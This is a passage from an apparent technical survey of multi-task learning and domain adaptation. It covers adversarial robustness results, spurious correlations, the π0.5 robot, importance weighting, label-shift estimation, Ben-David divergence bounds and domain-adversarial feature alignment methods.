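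Suppose an attacker wants to raise the average loss over M tasks. If the tasks' gradients are equally long but point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the average gradient is 1/√M times as long as each one. If every pair of gradients has correlation ρ, Mao and colleagues' formula becomes:

vulnerability ∝ √((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M)

With four unrelated tasks, the vulnerability is half that of a single task. If the tasks have a correlation of 0.5, it is 79% of the single-task value, and adding more tasks at that correlation cannot bring it below 71%.

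The formula does not cover an attacker who targets one task. To fool only the road camera's object head, an attacker can follow that head's gradient and ignore the distance head. Mao and colleagues tested this case by training 110 networks on pairs of tasks with indoor photographs. The main task did better under attack in 90 of the 110 pairs, with an average relative improvement of 10%.

These gains were too small to protect the networks from attack. On Cityscapes street scenes, the most damaging attack cut a single-task network's pixel-labelling score from 48.6 to 5.0. The best network trained on an extra task scored 6.2 under the same attack.

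In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tested the claim with 935 networks on the same collection of indoor photographs. Extra tasks helped against attacks that limit the overall size of the change to an image (ℓ₂ attacks), but did not reliably help against attacks that limit the change to each pixel (ℓ∞ attacks). With larger networks, 80% of the multi-task versions were more vulnerable to an attack on one task than their single-task counterparts.

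Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. In their tests of 110 pairs, Mao and colleagues let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 4 on a scale of 255. Ghamizi and colleagues usually allowed 8, and found that the benefit became unreliable above 4. Mao and colleagues also gave the extra task a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, while Ghamizi and colleagues weighted all tasks equally in their basic comparison.

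The two teams also measured success differently. Mao and colleagues compared performance under attack, while Ghamizi and colleagues measured how much an attack increased the error relative to its value on clean images. Suppose an attack raises a single-task network's error from 10 to 60 and a multi-task network's from 8 to 56. The multi-task network has the lower error both with and without the attack, but its relative increase is 6 and the single-task network's is 5, so it counts as more vulnerable by the second measure.

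In tests by Ghamizi and colleagues, tuning the task weights made a network that estimated depth and labelled pixels harder for a weak, standard attack to fool, but did not make it more robust. Under that attack, tuned weights reduced the relative increase in depth error from 5.7 to 1.3. Under Auto-PGD, an attack that adjusts its own step size, the increase was 17.2 with equal weights and 18.3 with tuned ones.

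Ghamizi and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability of the added task matters more than the number of tasks, and that developers should add tasks that are hard to attack. However, under Auto-PGD with equal task weights, edge detection was least vulnerable on its own. The other four tasks they examined each had at least one partner that reduced vulnerability, though for pixel labelling the reduction was tiny. Developers may be able to search for good partners using a small network, since vulnerability there correlated strongly (0.94) with vulnerability in a larger one.

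A follow-up, *GAT* (2023), combined selected extra tasks with adversarial training. On a set of chest X-rays under attack, this raised the model's score for separating positive from negative cases to 83%, up from 50%, which is no better than chance. Extra tasks therefore seem more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

### How a second task can spread a shortcut

Joint training can also make a network less robust to a new environment. Eavesdropping, in which one task uses a feature learned from another, does harm when that feature is a misleading shortcut. In *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network that learns to recognise both cows and scenery. The network needs pasture features to name the scene, and may then use them to detect cows.

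This happens when the labels of two tasks are correlated in the training data. Suppose the road camera must tell pedestrians from vehicles and also identify whether the ground is pavement or road. In training, there are equal numbers of pedestrians and vehicles, with 90% of pedestrians on the pavement and 90% of vehicles on the road. The network can tell pedestrians from vehicles by their outline 80% of the time, and it can identify the ground perfectly.

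| What the object head relies on | Accuracy in the training city | Accuracy where pedestrians and vehicles share all surfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 80% | 80% |
| Ground | 90% | 50% |

When outline and ground disagree in the training city, the ground indicates the correct object more often, so the best object head there relies on the ground. In the new city, that head does no better than guessing. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for two tasks with separate relevant features. If the two labels are correlated, the best classifier for each task also uses the other task's feature.

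In the earlier example, a network trained only to name objects could learn the same shortcut, but joint training forces the shared layers to represent the ground. To see whether this matters, Hu and colleagues trained single-task and multi-task networks on two artificial datasets, then tested them on data in which the correlation between the labels had changed. In one dataset, Multi-MNIST, each picture showed two handwritten digits, with one task for each digit.

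| Dataset and training | Training accuracy | Accuracy after the change | Share of reliance on irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-SEM, one task | 93.1% | 90.6% | 13% |
| Multi-SEM, two tasks | 93.6% | 88.2% | 25% |
| Multi-MNIST, one task | 98.1% | 87.4% | 26% |
| Multi-MNIST, two tasks | 98.7% | 84.6% | 33% |

The last column measures how strongly the prediction responds to features irrelevant to the correct answer. In Multi-MNIST, for example, the network trained on both tasks relied more on the left digit when it classified the right one. Joint training slightly raised training accuracy, so gradient conflict probably does not explain the drop in performance. The network learned both tasks well but relied on a relationship between the digits that did not hold outside the training data.

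Hu and colleagues' remedy, MT-CRL, divides the shared part into K modules Φᵢ and learns a weight Aₜᵢ between 0 and 1 for each task and module. The prediction for task t is:

ŷₜ = fₜ(Σᵢ Aₜᵢ Φᵢ(x))

Penalties push the modules to compute different things and each task to use only a few of them. Another penalty favours modules that are useful across several training distributions, so the model should learn to ignore a module for a task if it helps in only one distribution. On five datasets split by attributes such as a film's release date or a building's district, the method improved on ordinary multi-task learning by an average of 5.5%. The method needs training data in which the misleading correlation varies. If pedestrians are on the pavement equally often in every training city, the penalty cannot reveal that correlation as misleading.

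### Robots in unfamiliar homes

The experiments so far used a few tasks and small networks. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, used a much broader training mixture. Its model controls a wheeled robot with two arms. The model takes camera images and a command such as "clean the bedroom", predicts a smaller step such as "pick up the pillow", and then predicts the arm and wheel movements for that step.

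Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of data from wheeled robots doing housework in about 100 homes. They combined it with data from fixed arms in other homes, many kinds of robots in laboratories, and web images with captions, questions and object locations. These other sources supplied 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training. The model represented words, object locations and movements as sequences of symbols, so it learned every task by predicting the next symbol. A second phase concentrated on housework and added examples in which people guided a robot through a chore with commands phrased like speech.

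The model then did chores in three real homes that had contributed no training data. It put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and objects in drawers, which often took two to five minutes per chore. Black and colleagues report consistent success in each home. The model's training data included similar chores, so this is mainly evidence that it can handle new environments, with new rooms and objects, rather than new tasks.

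To measure the effect of variety, they trained versions on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations and tested them in mock homes that were not in the training data. Each version saw the same number of distinct examples in the second phase of training, so versions with more locations had fewer examples from each. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. This fits the theory of Maurer and colleagues that more examples of the same tasks cannot replace a greater variety of tasks.

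With training data from 104 locations, the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. Variety of location was not enough by itself, because a version trained only on wheeled-robot data from the 104 locations did much worse. A version trained only on wheeled-robot data from the test homes also did much worse, so the other data sources helped even when the training data included the test homes. Leaving out those sources also removed most of the training examples, so these two comparisons did not hold the total amount of data equal.

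Black and colleagues also removed individual sources to see which ones mattered.

| What they removed | Effect in unfamiliar mock homes |
|---|---|
| Fixed arms in other homes | Significantly worse at chores and at picking up named objects |
| Robots in laboratories | Significantly worse at chores and at picking up named objects |
| Both of these | Worse still at chores |
| Web data | No significant change in the main chore test, but worse with unfamiliar kinds of object and at choosing the next step |
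| Spoken-style commands | Significantly worse at chores |
| Step prediction during use only | Second-best version overall |
| Step prediction in training and use | Significantly worse at chores |

The results for step prediction fit Caruana's explanation of why extra tasks help. A model trained to predict steps did well even when it skipped that prediction during use, which means that much of the benefit came from learning the task. The full model also outperformed a version in which a human expert chose each step.

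Removing a source also reduces the total amount of data, so the ablations cannot show whether a source helped because of its content or its quantity. They also used only 10 trials per chore for each version. The comparison between π0.5 and an improved version of π0, the company's earlier model, is better controlled because both used the same robot data and a similar number of training steps. π0.5 did significantly better. Its extra examples came from the web and from step prediction, so the total data still differed, but additional robot recordings cannot explain the gain.

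Physical Intelligence calls the model "far from perfect". The robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, an arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

### Language models: new tasks and new subjects

Early evidence for multi-task training in language models concerned new tasks. In 2021, Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a language model on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, such as requests to translate a sentence or answer a question. They left out whole types of task and tested the model on those. The model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither received worked examples. That year, Sanh and colleagues found similar benefits with T0, a model about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3.

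These results helped establish *instruction tuning*, the practice of fine-tuning one model on many tasks phrased as instructions. They do not show that a model will handle the same task in a new domain, such as answering questions about hospital notes after training on questions about news. FLAN was also trained on more data than the starting model it outperformed, so that comparison did not control for data.

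More recent work trains models to reason by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out answers and receives rewards for good ones. *When Domains Interact* (2026) studies this with mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. It uses a method called GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each question and a program gives each answer a reward rᵢ. Training makes an answer more likely if its *advantage* is positive and less likely if it is negative:

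Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

If one of four answers is right and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. With several subjects, the training program draws a question from subject d with probability p(d), so the objective is Σ_d p(d)L_d. This is the weighted sum from ordinary multi-task learning, where each subject's weight is its share of the questions.

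The rescaling keeps a subject from dominating just because its rewards are larger. But if the answers to a question are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A subject that is too easy or too hard therefore influences training less than its share of questions suggests, and its influence changes as the model improves.

Researchers still disagree about whether training on one subject helps a model with others, the question posed in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025). *When Domains Interact* reports that training on one subject may help a second more than training on the second helps the first, and that the order of training matters. Good results on a mixture of subjects therefore do not show that the model will improve on a subject left out of training.

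A convincing test would compare training on one subject with training on several, keep the number of questions and training steps equal, and measure performance on a subject absent from both. But going from mathematics to logic puzzles changes both the inputs and the kind of problem. To isolate the effect of a new environment, the test would have to keep the problem the same and change only its setting, for example by training on calculations in textbook exercises and testing on the same calculations in engineering reports.

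## What unlabelled data from a new domain can guarantee

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the unlabelled target data, such as the road camera's night images, show which inputs occur in the new domain and how often, but not their correct labels. Any guarantee about target error therefore also needs an assumption about how labels in the two domains are related.

### Weighting the source examples

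The simplest assumption is covariate shift, under which each input keeps its correct output. A developer can then estimate a model's target error from labelled source data by giving more weight to inputs that are common in the target domain. Let pₛ(x) and pₜ(x) be the frequencies of input x in the source and target domains, and let ℓ(x) be the model's expected loss on x, which is the same in both. The expected loss in the target domain is:

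Rₜ = Σₓ pₜ(x) ℓ(x) = Σₓ pₛ(x) w(x) ℓ(x), where w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x)

The right-hand side is an average over source inputs, with each loss multiplied by the weight w(x). This method is *importance weighting*, which Shimodaira proposed for covariate shift in 2000. Developers can also use the weights in training, so that mistakes on inputs common in the target domain count more.

Suppose 90% of the road camera's labelled images were taken during the day, but 70% of the images in its new location will be taken at night. The model is wrong on 5% of day images and 30% of night images.

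| Images | Share of source | Share of target | Weight | Error rate | Contribution to weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 30% | 1/3 | 5% | 1.5% |
| Night | 10% | 70% | 7 | 30% | 21% |

The ordinary source error is 7.5%. The weighted error is 22.5%, which is exactly the target error, and the calculation uses no target labels.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the night images are a tenth of the source data but carry 70% of the weight. A common measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Here it is a fifth of the real sample, or about 2,000 for 10,000 labelled images. If only 1% of the source images showed night, it would be about 200.

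In this example, the weights come from counting day and night images. When inputs don't fall into obvious groups, a developer can train a classifier to tell source images from target images. With equal numbers of each, a night image comes from the target with probability 7/8, or odds of 7 to 1, which match its weight. But Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, caution that this approach has no theoretical guarantee that the estimated weights are correct.

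Importance weighting fails when the target contains inputs that never occur in the source. If every source image showed daytime and 70% of target images showed night, the weight for night images would be 0.7/0, which is undefined. We could use the labelled data to estimate only the day images' contribution to the target error, which is 1.5 percentage points. Depending on how the model did at night, the total target error could be anything from 1.5% to 71.5%.

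Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) point out in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that this failure is typical for inputs as complex as photographs. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so a developer has to decide which differences to ignore. The example treats all night images alike, so its weights would be misleading if the source nights were dry and the target nights rainy.

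### Correcting for a change in class frequencies

Under label shift, only the class frequencies change, so the right weight for a source example is its class's frequency in the target divided by that class's frequency in the source. The target frequencies are difficult to find without labels.

Lipton and colleagues estimate them from the mistakes a classifier makes on labelled source data. Consider again the lorries and vans, with one lorry for every three vans by day. Suppose a classifier reports "lorry" for 80% of lorries and 10% of vans. These rates stay the same at night because each class looks the same. If q is the share of lorries at night and the classifier reports "lorry" for 45% of vehicles, then:

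0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.45, so q = 0.35/0.7 = 50%

The weights are 50/25 = 2 for lorries and 50/75 = 2/3 for vans. The developer can retrain the classifier with these weights or use them to correct its probabilities. By day, a vehicle with the blurred outline is a lorry 40% of the time, so the odds are 2 to 3. Multiplying these odds by the ratio of the weights, 2 ÷ (2/3) = 3, gives 2 to 1, or 67%, which is the correct figure for the night.

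With more classes, the method uses a *confusion matrix* C. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the share of source examples that belong to class j and the classifier puts in class i. If μ lists how often the classifier predicts each class in the target domain, the weights are w = C⁻¹μ. Epidemiologists had used a similar correction for imperfect screening tests since the 1960s.

The classifier can be inaccurate, but it must respond differently to different classes. In the example, the calculation divides by 0.7, the difference between the two reporting rates. If the rates were 45% and 35%, it would divide by 0.1, and a 1-point error in the observed share of "lorry" reports would become a 10-point error in q. If the rates were equal, the method would not work. The source data must also include every class that occurs in the target.

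The estimate can be badly wrong if the classes change in appearance. Suppose lorries still make up half the traffic at night, but in the dark the classifier reports only 50% of them as lorries, down from 80%. It then reports "lorry" for 30% of all vehicles, and the formula estimates that lorries make up 29% of traffic. Lipton and colleagues suggest checking whether the source inputs, after weighting, resemble the target inputs. A clear mismatch suggests that label shift is the wrong assumption.

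In tests on handwritten digits, the method's error appeared to fall faster with more data than the error of kernel mean matching, an older technique that became impractical above about 8,000 examples. The paper's experiments created shifts by resampling existing datasets, so the method's central assumption was guaranteed to hold. The paper also warns that correcting a classifier when no shift has occurred might damage it, and recommends testing for a shift first.

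*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two alternatives. RLLS adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to 1, which limits the effect of noisy estimates. MLLS finds the class frequencies that best explain the classifier's outputs on the target data, treating those outputs as true probabilities.

### A bound for more general shifts

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a guarantee that assumes neither covariate shift nor label shift. Let H be the set of classifiers under consideration. With unlimited data, every classifier h in H with two possible outputs satisfies:

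target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

Estimating the first term requires only labelled source data. The second term is half of d, a *divergence* between the source and target input distributions. The third, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier in H can reach. An earlier version of the bound, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, did not have the factor of ½.

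The basic *H-divergence* is twice the largest difference, over all classifiers in H, between how often a classifier outputs 1 in the source and how often it does so in the target. The 2010 bound uses a variant, the *HΔH-divergence*, which compares how often two classifiers disagree:

d = 2 × max |Pₛ(h ≠ h′) − Pₜ(h ≠ h′)|, over all pairs h, h′ in H

The proof compares h with h\*, the classifier that achieves λ. Suppose h is wrong on 7.5% of source inputs, and h\* is wrong on 2% of source inputs and 3% of target inputs, so λ is 5%. The two classifiers disagree on at most 9.5% of source inputs and so, by the definition of d, on at most 9.5% + ½d of target inputs. Where they agree, h is wrong only if h\* is, which adds at most 3%. So h is wrong on at most 12.5% + ½d of target inputs, which equals its source error (7.5%) plus ½d plus λ (5%).

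This guarantee can be very loose. In the day-and-night example, night images make up 10% of the source and 70% of the target. If two classifiers in H disagree on exactly the night images, d is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The bound is then 7.5% + 60% + 5% = 72.5%, although the real error is 22.5%.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended the divergence to other losses, such as squared error, and proved a bound that is sometimes tighter. If H contains one classifier, with 10% error in both domains, their bound is 10% plus the divergence term, while the Ben-David bound is 30% plus the same term. Their bound also contains terms that depend on target labels.

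### Estimating the divergence

To estimate the H-divergence, a developer mixes equal numbers of unlabelled source and target inputs and trains a classifier to tell which domain each came from. If *err* is the lowest error rate that any classifier in H reaches on this task, the estimate is:

d = 2(1 − 2·err)

If the domains are indistinguishable, the classifier's error is 50% and d is 0. If the classifier always identifies the domain, d is 2 and the bound guarantees nothing. In the day-and-night example, the best classifier labels night images "target" and day images "source". It is wrong for 10% of source images and 30% of target images, an average of 20%, so d is again 1.2.

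Training a classifier to tell the two domains apart is a useful diagnostic but not a strict guarantee. Finding the classifier with the lowest error is computationally hard, and a worse classifier makes the domains look more alike than they are. The bound on error in the new domain also requires an upper limit on the HΔH-divergence, while this procedure gives a lower one.

With finite data, the bound has a further term for sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues studied product reviews, using linear classifiers with 1,600 words and phrases as features and 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews per type of product. With these numbers, the sampling term is about 9, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take about 100 million reviews from each domain. Still, source domains with a larger estimated divergence from the target led to higher target error.

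The 2007 paper also illustrates why a small divergence is not enough. The task was to identify parts of speech in biomedical abstracts after training on 100 labelled sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Ben-David and colleagues compared three representations of the words.

| Representation | Training loss on source | Estimated divergence | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.80 | 25.3% |
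| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.22 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.21 | 21.6% |

The random projection made the domains look alike by discarding information that the task needed. Structural correspondence learning, which relates words to features common in both domains, kept more of that information and had the lowest target error.

### The term that needs target labels

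Measuring λ requires target labels, because it depends on how well a classifier does in the target domain. Ben-David and colleagues remark that with enough labels to measure λ accurately, nobody would need to adapt a source classifier. For the product reviews, they assumed λ was negligible, since words of praise and complaint mean much the same for most products.

The road camera's bicycle problem shows that λ can be large without any sign in the unlabelled data. Suppose 4% of images in both domains show someone pushing a bicycle, and the correct label is "cyclist" by day and "pedestrian" at night. If those images look the same in both domains, any single classifier mislabels each of them in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 4% however similar the unlabelled images are.

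Many adaptation algorithms, discussed in the next section, train features to reduce the divergence. Johansson and colleagues point out that this can increase λ without the developer noticing.

### Assumptions that sound sufficient

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that covariate shift plus either a small divergence or a small λ alone is not enough in general for successful adaptation, whatever the algorithm and however much labelled source data and unlabelled target data a developer has. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough if H contains a good classifier.

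Low divergence and covariate shift are not enough. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000. The source contains the odd numbers, all labelled 0, and the target contains the even numbers. Each classifier in H outputs 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it, so any two of them disagree on an interval. Every interval contains almost equal shares of the odd and even numbers, so the divergence is at most 0.002. Covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are, because no number occurs in both domains.

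The even numbers could all have the label 0 or all have the label 1, and the training data would be identical in both cases. Any classifier's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

A second construction covers the case where λ is low and the divergence is large. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels are 1 except between 0.7 and 0.9, where they are 0. All target inputs lie above 0.9. The cut-off with the lowest source error is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the source. Reweighting the source to resemble the target leaves only examples above 0.9, all labelled 1, which moves the cut-off to 1.

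| Method | Target error if the target labels are 1 | Target error if the target labels are 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Source data without reweighting | 100% | 0% |
| Source data with reweighting | 0% | 100% |

λ is 20% in one case and 10% in the other, and narrower intervals make it as small as desired. In the formal proof, the source and target inputs above 0.9 alternate like the odd and even numbers, so covariate shift holds in both cases. Reweighting can therefore turn complete success into complete failure, and the available data can't reveal which case applies.

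If each target input has only a tiny chance of appearing in the source, a learner will rarely see one there, so the problem remains. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled target data, so unlabelled data provably help.

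These are worst cases, and real labels rarely alternate between neighbouring inputs. The 2007 paper had already argued that such examples do not occur in realistic problems, where the correct labelling rule is about equally simple in both domains. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) replace the worst case with an average over possible problems, each with a prior probability. In the odd-and-even example, if the label 0 had a 95% chance of being correct for all the even numbers, always answering 0 would give an average error of 5%. They prove that every algorithm has a minimum error, determined by how uncertain the target labels remain after seeing the data. But a developer must supply the prior probabilities, which are an assumption about the labels.

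### Bounding the error of one classifier

The Ben-David bound covers every classifier in H, but a developer usually cares about only one. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, get a tighter result by considering only that classifier. They keep it fixed and train a second one, the *critic*, to agree with it on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The critic represents a possible true labelling that fits the source data but gives the developer's classifier a high error on the target.

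Suppose the classifier has a source error of 8%, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of source inputs and 30% of target inputs. The estimated bound on target error is 8% + (30% − 2%) = 36%. With 10,000 examples from each domain, allowing for sampling error at 99% confidence raises the bound to about 39%.

The bound holds if, from source to target, the classifier's disagreement with the true labels increases by no more than its disagreement with the critic. Apart from sampling error, this condition is equivalent to the bound, so checking it requires target labels. The evidence for it is experimental. Rosenfeld and Garg tested their method, DIS², on 11 image datasets and compared it with methods that estimate accuracy from a model's confidence. The first two columns of results exclude models trained to make source and target features indistinguishable.

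| Method | Average gap between predicted and true error | True error within the prediction | Same, for models trained to make the domains indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% of cases | 2% of cases |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| DIS², using the model's final outputs | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| DIS², using the model's features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |

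The confidence-based estimates were closer to the true error on average but usually too optimistic, especially when that error was high. DIS² was less reliable for models trained to suppress the differences between domains, because the critic needs those differences to disagree on the target alone.

The bound also depends on the critic, since a weak one makes the target error look too low. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that Rosenfeld and Garg's training loss can lead to the wrong critic, even with unlimited data. A replacement loss without this flaw produced a critic with greater disagreement in almost 80% of the scenarios tested.

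### Learners that can decline to answer

Another approach is to let the algorithm reject a new domain that looks too different from the source. In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), the algorithm uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data to either reject the target domain or return a classifier. If it accepts, the classifier's target error must be below a chosen limit with high probability. The algorithm must also usually accept when the two input distributions are identical, so it can't meet the error requirement by always rejecting.

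*PQ learning*, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets the algorithm refuse individual inputs instead. It may refuse only a small share of source inputs, and it must rarely give a wrong answer on a target input that it accepts. The road camera could then label clear images and pass foggy ones to a person.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient algorithm of the first type can be turned into one of the second. Each time the first algorithm rejects a target domain, its decision gives a little information about how source and target inputs differ. The conversion combines many such decisions to divide the inputs into regions. The resulting algorithm refuses inputs from regions found almost entirely in the target. In regions where the first algorithm accepts, it uses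 the classifiers that the first algorithm returned. The remaining regions are so rare in the target that mistakes there matter little.

The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the input distributions, an efficient algorithm of either type for linear classifiers would solve a learning problem that researchers have long failed to solve efficiently. Klivans and colleagues avoided this difficulty for linear classifiers by letting the algorithm request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target data.

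Both types of guarantee assume that the same labelling rule applies in both domains. An algorithm could refuse to label foggy images because they look unfamiliar, but it would have no basis for refusing a familiar image of someone pushing a bicycle, even if the correct label had changed.

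## Making source and target features look alike

Many adaptation methods train a network's features to reduce the source error and the divergence between the domains, the two terms of the Ben-David bound that can be estimated without target labels. If day and night images produced the same distribution of features, a classifier trained on day images might also work at night. But it will work only if night-time pedestrians get the features of daytime pedestrians rather than those of vehicles, which unlabelled images can't guarantee.

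### The domain-adversarial network

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built the best-known method of this kind, the *domain-adversarial neural network* (DANN). Its *feature extractor* φ and *label head* h work as in an ordinary network. DANN adds a *domain classifier* c, which uses the same features to predict whether the image came from the source or the target. For the road camera, one training step goes as follows:

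1. The program takes a batch of images, half of them labelled day images and half unlabelled night images, and computes features for all of them.
2. The label head classifies the day images, and a comparison with their labels gives the label loss L_y. The night images have no labels, so they don't affect this loss.
3. The domain classifier predicts "day" or "night" for every image, which gives the domain loss L_d. The program knows which set each image came from, so nobody has to label anything for this step.
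4. The program adjusts the label head to lower L_y and the domain classifier to lower L_d. It adjusts the feature extractor to lower L_y and *raise* L_d.

The combined objective is:

E = L_y(h ∘ φ) − λ L_d(c ∘ φ)

Training looks for a φ and h that minimise E and a c that maximises it. The number λ sets how much weight the method gives to hiding the domain, compared with classifying source images correctly. If g_y and g_d are the gradients of the two losses and η is the step size, each weight θ in the feature extractor changes like this:

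θ ← θ − η(g_y − λg_d)

If the second minus sign were a plus, this would be ordinary multi-task learning with domain recognition as an extra task, and the features would become better at separating day from night. For a weight with g_y = 0.3 and g_d = 0.5, and with λ = 1, multi-task learning would use a gradient of 0.8 and lower the weight, while DANN uses −0.2 and raises it. Raising it makes the label loss slightly worse and the domains harder to tell apart.

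Standard training software only minimises losses, so *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced a *gradient reversal layer* between the features and the domain classifier. The layer passes the features forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. Ganin and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 1 as λ = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the fraction of training completed, so λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 after half. The low starting value limits the effect of the domain classifier's noisy early signals. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier.

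Here, "adversarial" refers to the competition between the feature extractor and the domain classifier, not to the deliberately altered inputs of adversarial training. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (Wilson and Cook, 2018) compares this competition with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones.

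A weak domain classifier can make features look aligned when they are not. Ganin and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantee holds only if the domain classifier can represent every function that the label head can.

### The original experiments

Ganin and colleagues tested DANN on small images of digits and traffic signs. MNIST contains handwritten digits on a plain background, MNIST-M blends those digits with patches of colour photographs, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The last column gives the share of the gap that DANN closed between the source-only baseline and a network trained with target labels.

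| Source and target | Source only | DANN | Trained with target labels | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% | 56% |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% | 80% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% | 43% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% | 46% |

DANN failed to adapt from MNIST to SVHN. It did no better than the unadapted network, which got about 25% of the house numbers right. Ganin and colleagues suggest that results in the two directions differed because of the features the networks had before adaptation. A network trained on the varied SVHN images already gave the two datasets fairly similar features, while one trained on MNIST separated them strongly.

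DANN helped less on product reviews. Over 12 pairs of product types, a small DANN averaged 76.3% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the same network without the domain classifier. An older method, which learns features by reconstructing reviews from corrupted copies, raised the ordinary network's average to 80.3%, even though its features made the product types easier to tell apart than the raw text did. Adding DANN to those features brought the average to 81.3%. Good adaptation therefore doesn't require low divergence, which is consistent with the Ben-David bound because the bound is only an upper limit on the target error.

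### Matching averages and covariances

Simpler methods replace the domain classifier with a formula for the distance D between the two sets of features. The whole network then minimises a single loss, L_y + λD, so no part of it is trained against another.

Matching the average features would be the simplest choice, but very different distributions can have the same average. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares many statistics at once by means of a *kernel* k, a function that measures the similarity of two feature vectors. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical vectors and near 0 for distant ones. If s and s′ are source features and t and t′ are target features, then:

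MMD² = average k(s, s′) + average k(t, t′) − 2 × average k(s, t)

MMD² is small when source images resemble target images about as much as images within each domain resemble one another. The kernel implicitly turns each feature vector into a longer list of statistics, and MMD² is the squared distance between the two domains' average lists. *Deep Transfer Learning with Joint Adaptation Networks* (2016) explains that, with a rich enough kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

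*Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks* (2015) applied MMD with several kernels to the last three layers of an eight-layer image network. It kept the first three layers fixed and fine-tuned the next two, on the grounds that early layers compute general features and late layers compute task-specific ones.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares how the features vary together. If C_S and C_T are the covariance matrices of the source and target features and d is the number of features, *Deep CORAL* (2016) defines the loss as:

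CORAL loss = ‖C_S − C_T‖²/(4d²)

The squared norm is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries. Comparing covariances takes little computation, but it misses any difference that doesn't affect them. The table gives an example with one feature, which equals −1 for half the source images and 1 for the other half. The MMD column uses the kernel above with σ = 1.

| Feature values in the target | Difference in averages | CORAL loss | MMD² |
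|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for every image | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 for half, 3 for half | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| −2 for an eighth, 0 for three-quarters, 2 for an eighth | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

Only MMD detects all three differences. But a low MMD doesn't mean that adaptation will succeed. Johansson and colleagues constructed two problems, one in which the source covers every target input and one in which much of the target lies outside the source. The second had the lower MMD.

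Every such distance is zero if the network gives all images the same features, but those features would be useless. The label loss prevents this, so *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) trains with the label loss and the distance together. It argues that training with the label loss alone would probably overfit to the source.

### Taking predicted classes into account

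Aligning all the features at once can match night-time pedestrians with daytime vehicles. The *conditional domain adversarial network* (CDAN), from *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017), makes this easier to detect by giving the domain classifier the label head's predictions as well as the features. It multiplies the feature vector f by each class's predicted probability and joins the results:

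input to domain classifier = (p₁f, p₂f, …, p_k f)

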